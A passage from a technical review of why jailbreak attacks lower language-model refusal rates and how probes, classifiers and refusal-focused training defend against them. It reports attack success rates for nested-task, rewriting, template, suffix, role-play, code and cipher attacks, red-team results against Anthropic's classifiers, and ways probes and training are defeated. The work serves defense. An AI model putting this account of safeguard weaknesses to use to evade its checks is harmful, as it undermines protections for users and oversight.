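The refusal signal just before the answer gave less consistent results. The researchers used text-only requests to learn how the signal relates to refusal, then predicted the image's effect on refusal from the change in the signal. The prediction accounted for 56% of the change in refusal in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% in LLaVA-Clean. In MiMo-VL, it was about twice the actual change. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA-Mixed, the signal hardly changed although refusals rose by 19 and 15 points, so the image must have raised refusals in some way that this signal doesn't capture.

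In the most direct test, the researchers edited Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden state at the last input token, in a layer halfway through the model. They averaged the change that the image made to this hidden state, then added the average for text-only requests and subtracted it for requests with an image.

| 100 harmless requests | Refused | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 44 | |
| plus the image's shift | 65 | +21 |
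| plus a random direction | 39 | −5 |
| With blank image | 81 | |
| minus the image's shift | 64 | −17 |
| minus a random direction | 79 | −2 |

Each edit reproduced or undid about half of the image's effect, while the random direction made no clear difference. The researchers didn't report this test for harmful requests, because the model refused 97 of 100 with or without the image. The test therefore can't show whether the shift affects sensitivity.

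These results fit a moved threshold (case B, or its reverse in models that became stricter) better than blindness. In MiMo-VL, the fall in d' suggests that the image also weakened the link to the decision. The researchers explicitly make no claim about whether the image changes a model's judgment of harm. This caution is justified because a model could reassess the request at the tokens after the image, and the unchanged states at the request would not show this.

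### Separating recognition from the refusal itself

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the link between recognition and refusal in the two parts of each layer, attention and the feed-forward network (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). They measured what each part adds to the hidden state at the position from which the model produces its first word.

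Their recognition score comes from linear probes that detect harmfulness in the attention outputs of a few selected layers. For the other score, they read the hidden state as if it were the model's final output and compared the probabilities of two sets of words:

E = ln[P(refusal words) / P(compliance words)]

The refusal words include "sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance words include "sure" and "here". The writing score is the average amount by which the selected feed-forward networks raise E. Raising E by 1 multiplies the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word by about 2.7.

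In 18 pairs of base and chat models, harmfulness was easier to read from attention outputs than from feed-forward outputs. Training a base model into a chat model didn't systematically make harmfulness easier to read, but in all 18 pairs it strengthened the refusal signal that feed-forward networks add for harmful requests. A model could therefore fail to refuse because its recognition of harm is weak, or because its feed-forward networks add too little refusal signal despite adequate recognition.

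Weng and colleagues tested whether the two stages are connected by inserting attention outputs from a harmful request into the model's run on the paired benign request. They then repeated the edit while restoring the benign run's original feed-forward outputs in later layers. The table shows how many of 100 benign requests each model refused with reasoning switched off.

| | Unedited | Attention outputs inserted | Later feed-forward outputs also restored |
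|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, inserting outputs from a harmful request caused refusals of a benign one, and most of that effect depended on the later feed-forward networks. In Qwen3.5, the inserted outputs had no effect on refusals. With reasoning switched on, they changed refusals by no more than two in 100 in any of the three models tested that way.

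Restoring later layers will often undo some of an earlier edit, whatever those layers do, so the comparison needs controls. On separate requests, restoring feed-forward outputs removed 26.5% to 82.8% of the change in E, depending on the model. Restoring attention outputs in the same layers removed at most 19.2%, and in two of the three models it made the change larger. The exact choice of layers mattered less than the choice between feed-forward and attention outputs. In Gemma, restoring the selected feed-forward networks removed 82.3% of the effect of inserting harmful outputs into benign runs, and restoring a random set of later ones removed 73.5%.

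### Recognition and writing under different attacks

Weng and colleagues used the two scores to compare four kinds of attack on three models. They plotted the average scores for each group and compared them with plain harmful requests that the models refused, which scored high on both.

| Attack | Recognition score | Writing score | Success | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request nested in another task | Lowest of the four | Relatively low | Highest | A or C, possibly D |
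| Rewriting refined over several attempts | Higher | Weak | High | D or B |
| Automatically evolved template | Higher | Weak | High | D or B |
| Optimized suffix | Not singled out | Close to plain harmful requests | Lower | No clear failure |

The last column is an interpretation based on the worked example. Weng and colleagues describe the nested attack as consistent with bypassing recognition. They describe the next two attacks as leaving some harmfulness information in place while refusal writing stays weak. The suffixes came from an existing collection and may not have been optimized for these models, which could explain both their lower success and their nearly normal writing score.

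This comparison relies only on readings, because the edits used plain harmful and benign requests rather than attacks. The edits show a link from recognition to refusal in some models, but not that any of these attacks breaks it. The averages also mix successful and failed attempts, so an attack that usually succeeds will tend to have a low writing score because the model is usually about to answer.

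Unless researchers also test harmless requests in the same wrappers, they can't use a low recognition score to tell case A from case C, or weak writing after adequate recognition to tell case D from case B.

The recognition score is also ambiguous because it is measured at the last input token, where attention collects information from earlier tokens. A low score could mean that the model never recognized the harm, or that it recognized the harm at the request's tokens but the wrapper kept that information from reaching the end of the prompt. The low scores that Weng and colleagues attribute to a failure of recognition could therefore come from the same weakened link that Chowdhury and colleagues found in role-play. Measuring the harm signal at the request's tokens as well, for nested requests and matched harmless requests in the same wrapper, would help distinguish these explanations.

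## Choosing a defense from the diagnosis

Role-play and code attacks both make models refuse less often, but role-play seems to weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, while code seems to keep the model from recognizing the harm. A defense that works against one may therefore do little against the other.

### Moving the threshold back

In case B of the worked example, the attack raised the refusal threshold from 1 to 3, so lowering it by 2 inside the wrapper restores the old refusal rates. Outside the wrapper the threshold is still 1, and the same change would lower it to −1.

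| Threshold lowered by | Wrapped harmful requests refused | Wrapped harmless requests refused | Ordinary harmless requests refused, if the change reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

A developer can avoid most of this over-refusal by lowering the threshold only when a detector flags the wrapper. If the detector flagged 90% of wrapped requests and 2% of ordinary ones, the model would refuse 87.1% of wrapped harmful requests and 17.2% of ordinary harmless ones.

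A system prompt is the easiest way to lower the threshold, but its effect may be too small. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, the average c was 0.25 lower under prompts to refuse than under prompts to answer. Lowering a threshold of 3 by that much would raise refusals of harmful requests only from 30.9% to 40.1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven defenses for Vicuna 7B in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, including a system prompt that encourages refusal. They adapted their attack to each defense. It succeeded 74% of the time on the undefended model, and the system prompt made no clear difference.

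Steering can move the refusal threshold further, but it can also make models refuse more benign requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues used it to counter the effect of a role-play scenario, refusals of benign requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Llama's refusals of harmful requests rose by 59.2 points, but by only 18.8 when the wrapper included a persona.

Steering only some requests doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *HARC* includes a conditional steering method as a baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method cut average attack success only from 43.0% to 35.5%, while refusals of XSTest's safe questions rose from 10.9% to 28.3% and accuracy on math problems fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. It did less damage to Qwen2.5 7B but cut attack success only from 63.2% to 58.9%. The researchers were comparing it with their own method, and a better detector might improve the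 results.

A lower threshold can also offset a common shift (case C), in which the wrapper makes every request look less harmful. Any filter that uses the harm signal also needs a lower cut-off for wrapped requests. A developer can set this cut-off by scoring harmless requests in the wrapper and choosing the value that flags an acceptable share of them.

To check either repair, the developer remeasures H and F for matched pairs inside the wrapper, and F for ordinary requests. Both rates inside the wrapper should match those for plain requests, and over-refusal of ordinary requests should not rise.

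### Reading the harm signal directly

If the model recognizes the harm but the link to its decision is weak (case D), a filter can read the harm signal at the request and block the request itself. Zhao and colleagues built a filter of this kind, called Latent Guard. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of the request, once over harmful examples that the model refused (μ⁺) and once over harmless examples that it answered (μ⁻). A new request with hidden state h gets the score

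average over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)],

where cos is the cosine similarity. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is zero or higher.

Latent Guard detected 75% of persuasion attacks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Zhao and colleagues describe its performance across different kinds of jailbreak as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3's. But detection rates don't measure how often a filter flags harmless requests, so a fair comparison also needs harmless requests in the same persuasive style, with both filters set to the same false-alarm rate.

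In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful requests, reworded to look less harmful, and 536 harmless ones that either sounded alarming or came in jailbreak-style wrappers. To match false-alarm rates, they set each filter's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives medians across models.

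| | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | | 32% |
| Latent Guard, as published | 0.62 | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's method at the last input token | 0.78 | 44% |

Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the models refused on their own. A different threshold would not have fixed this. In a subset where harmful and harmless requests had similar jailbreak wrapping, Latent Guard's hit rate at the published threshold exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 4 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap for Llama Guard 3 was 50 points.

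Reading the last input token worked better, but the score there mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this by comparing pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. The two models' scores ranked these requests similarly at the end of the request, but at the last input token each model's score tended to follow its own decision. If a wrapper has weakened the link between recognition and refusal, a filter that reads the last input token is likely to miss the same requests as the model.

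Part of the advantage at the last token also came from how the researchers labeled responses. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a check of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 responses gave harmful help. The filter therefore gets credit for catching some requests that the model had refused in other words or answered safely.

Despite these results, a defense that reads the harm signal could still work against role-play attacks. Most of the harmful requests had new wording, which can weaken the harm signal, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues left the request readable inside the wrapper. Persuasive framing was also an exception to the overall result. The models refused only 4.7% of these requests, while filters that read the end of the request caught as many as 26%. In all 15 models, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind also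 ranked these requests better than a sentence-embedding classifier did.

In practice, a filter works alongside the model's own refusals. Llama Guard 3 caught about 19% of the harmful requests that the models answered, so adding it would raise the share of harmful requests stopped from 32% to about 45%, and raise false alarms from 4.5% to as much as 9%. If the model instead lowered its own threshold until it refused 9% of harmless requests, the equal-variance formula predicts that it would refuse 46% of harmful ones. A fair test of a new filter therefore compares it with a lower threshold at the same total false-alarm rate. The filter's overall hit rate isn't enough, because the filter may mostly block attacks that would have failed anyway, as Luo and colleagues' did.

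### Filters that read more of the model

Latent Guard reads one token and weights every layer equally. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built SIREN, a filter that uses more of the model's internal state. For each layer, they average the activations over all tokens and train a linear probe on the averages, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights toward zero. They keep the averages with the largest weights, scale them by how well that layer's probe performs, and feed the results from all layers into a small neural network. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the filter needs only 14 million trainable parameters.

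SIREN's average F1 score on seven safety benchmarks was 86.7, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard, a guard model built from the same 4-billion-parameter model. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the filter flags.) But SIREN was trained on the training portions of those benchmarks, which probably helped. It also scored 88.3 on WildGuard, a benchmark that covers jailbreaks, below Qwen3Guard's 90.6. Better evidence for SIREN comes from a benchmark of harmful reasoning traces that it wasn't trained on, where its 8-billion-parameter version beat the matching guard model by an average of 11.2 points.

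Averaging over all tokens could work poorly against role-play attacks, because a long wrapper contributes more tokens to the average than a short request. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, keep token positions separate. In 40 pairs of prompts, they copied hidden states from a harmful prompt into a harmless one to see which copies caused a refusal. The effect was strongest just after the harmful word, in the middle layers, and weaker at the last token. Their detector therefore looks for a pattern across tokens and layers, including the tokens before an optimized suffix, which the suffix can't change.

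The detector caught more than 85% of optimized-suffix attacks and more than 97% of attacks with automatically evolved templates when its threshold was set to flag 10% of XSTest's safe questions. Without the detector, Mistral 7B, one of the models, resisted only 3.2% of the template attacks. XSTest's questions have no jailbreak wrappers, so the 10% rate doesn't measure how often the detector would flag a harmless request inside an attack template. The researchers also describe encoded requests as a boundary case for their method.

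*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports another promising result for a detector that follows the harm signal from layer to layer. On a benchmark of disguised requests, the detector had an F1 score of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model. This score is hard to compare with Latent Guard's poor results on requests from the same source, because F1 doesn't show how many harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers the detector flagged.

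### Tying recognition to refusal

A developer can also train the model so that its own recognition of harm leads to refusal. *HARC* does this with small trainable additions to the model's weights and a loss that strengthens both the harm signal and the refusal signal on harmful requests. The training involves these steps:

1. At two to four selected layers, compute the harm signal p_harm as the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harm direction. Compute the refusal signal p_ref in the same way, from the last token before the answer and the refusal direction.
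2. For a harmful request, add the penalty max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref), where m is the minimum that each signal should reach.
3. For a harmless request, add max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalizes any positive signal.
4. Apply the same penalties to the hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using separate harm and refusal directions for answers.
5. Add a penalty for changing the model's word probabilities on harmless requests, and another for failing to produce a standard refusal on harmful ones.
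6. Every 200 training steps, compute the directions again and blend them with the old ones, because training gradually changes the hidden states.

Suppose m is 0.5 and a harmful request has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term in step 2 is zero and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. Each term depends on only one signal, so the penalty doesn't make refusal depend on recognizing harm. Training both signals on the same requests is meant to connect them, and the harm and refusal directions were more closely aligned after training.

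The next table gives attack success rates before and after training, followed by refusals of harmless requests from two over-refusal benchmarks.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting refined over several attempts | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested scenario | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
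| Code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average attack success | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. In Qwen, over-refusal fell on both XSTest and CoCoNot. In Llama, it fell on XSTest but rose slightly on CoCoNot. Another method that also retrains the hidden states cut average attack success in Qwen further, to 1.9%, but the model then refused every safe question in XSTest.

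Ordinary training on the same requests, with refusals as the target answers, was less effective. It left average attack success at 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen, and more than doubled refusals on XSTest in both models. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from strengthening the two signals, because the ordinary training also lacked the penalty for changing answers to harmless requests.

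The small effect on code attacks fits the diagnosis of blindness, since a method that strengthens recognition can do little when the model doesn't recognize the harm. The researchers' more specific explanation is that hidden states perpendicular to both directions produce almost no training signal. Their formula doesn't support this, because a cosine changes fastest when the two vectors are perpendicular. Perhaps the training data contained too few harmful requests written as code. Training had more effect on code attacks in Llama 3.1 70B, where it cut their success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%.

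The tests also don't show whether the training restored the model's sensitivity to harm inside the attacks. XSTest and CoCoNot measure over-refusal without jailbreak wrappers, so a model that had learned to refuse anything persuasive or fictional could have produced similar results. The researchers didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the method, and they found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

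### When the prompt no longer reveals the harm

In case A, the attack reduces d' to 0.5. To refuse 93.3% of harmful requests again, the model would have to lower its threshold to −1, and it would then refuse 84.1% of harmless requests in the same wrapper. The same tradeoff applies to any filter that uses this weakened signal, whatever its cut-off, so the developer needs evidence from outside the signal.

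The harm signal can return once the model starts to write, as the readings in *HARC* showed, so a defense may be able to detect it in the answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) proposes a detector that measures, at each new token, how far the hidden state has moved toward a region typical of harmful requests. Jiao and colleagues also ran SIREN on unfinished answers, averaging over the tokens written so far. It detected harm better than a version of Qwen3Guard designed for this task, although SIREN had not been trained on unfinished answers.

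A detector that reads the answer can react only after the model has written some of it, so the developer must either delay the text or accept that users will see the beginning of some harmful answers. A detector cut-off set using ordinary prose may also miss harmful code, since in *HARC* the harm signal recovered less in code answers than in others.

Training the model or its filter on disguised harmful requests could restore its ability to recognize harm in the prompt, but the training data must also include harmless requests in the same disguise. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on a set that included harmless requests with alarming words. When they set the threshold using only such requests, a linear probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the models refused. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, while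 the models refused only 4% of them. The probe had learned to tolerate alarming words, but this did not carry over to unfamiliar wrappers.

For a cipher or text encoding, a simpler option is to decode the request and give the plain text to a separate classifier. Bin Safi's results support decoding first, because decoding usually led to more refusals. The classifier should also see the model's answer, because an attacker can ask for an encoded answer too. A classifier that reads only the encoded text may miss the harm, as the model does.

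A separate classifier can be much stronger than a probe against an attacker who adapts. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checked both prompts and answers cut attack success from 74% to 3%. An attacker can defeat a probe by optimizing inputs against it, and a probe in the same test blocked none of the attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary harmful and benign prompts. The guard model was weaker against a different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts. That attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

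### Probes and classifiers in deployment

Companies that run large chat services need very low false-alarm rates. Anthropic's 2025 system checked the user's input with one classifier and the model's output with another. It refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, which refuses 0.05%.

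These rates require much better separation than in the worked example. If nearly all production traffic is harmless, a refusal rate of 0.05% puts the threshold 3.29 standard deviations above the harmless mean. With a d' of 2.5, the classifier would catch only 21% of harmful requests. Catching 93.3% would require a d' of about 4.8. Separation that large is more realistic for a narrow target, and Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

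The older system had trouble with attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or disguised the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier" that reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. Paid testers looked for attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one.

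That is about half as many per attempt, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. More encouragingly, one tester took 100 hours to find an attack that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, while the four such attacks against the old system took an average of 27 hours to find.

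The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the old classifiers, so Anthropic added a first stage that uses less. False alarms are acceptable at this stage because it passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe that reads the model's hidden states as the model writes. During training, the probe's scores are averaged over a sliding window of tokens so that a whole answer isn't marked as harmful because of one unusual token. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

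The final system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic measured the system's 0.05% refusal rate on production traffic, without letting it block anything. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours across the systems, and none found an attack on this one that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence for using probes together with other classifiers, but it doesn't show that a probe would be enough by itself.

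Google's experience also supports combining them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes need little extra computation because they use hidden states the model has already computed, but those trained on short prompts didn't work reliably on long ones. Training on long prompts was more than ten times as expensive, for similar results. The researchers say they haven't fully solved the problems of jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations.

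### Combining defenses

A developer who isn't sure of the diagnosis may want several defenses, but they help most when they fail on different requests. If two defenses let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two defenses that each let through 20% of attacks would together let through 4% if their failures are independent, but 13.6% if those failures have a correlation of 0.6. The correlation would probably be high for two filters that read the same weakened harm signal. It might be lower for one filter that checks the prompt and another that checks the finished answer.

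Testing each defense separately can make the combined system look better than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the performance of their seven-part system from tests of its parts, then attacked the complete system. Wherever they had enough data to compare, more attacks succeeded than they had estimated. The complete system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%. Measuring H and F therefore requires testing the complete system with attacks that adapt to it.

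| Diagnosis | Defense to try first | Test that would show it working |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness (A) | A classifier that reads the decoded request and the answer, or training on harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise | At the old false-alarm rate, the system stops more harmful requests in that disguise, including ones unlike its training examples |
| Raised threshold (B) | A lower threshold only for requests in the wrapper | H and F inside the wrapper return to their plain values, and over-refusal of ordinary requests doesn't rise |
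| Common shift (C) | A lower threshold inside the wrapper, with a matching cut-off for any filter that reads the harm signal | The model and the filter each have the same H and F on wrapped pairs as on plain ones |
| Weakened link (D) | A filter that reads the harm signal at the request, or training that ties this signal to refusal | The filter catches harmful requests that the model answers, and does so better than a text-only classifier at the same false-alarm rate; after training, d' from refusals rises inside the wrapper |
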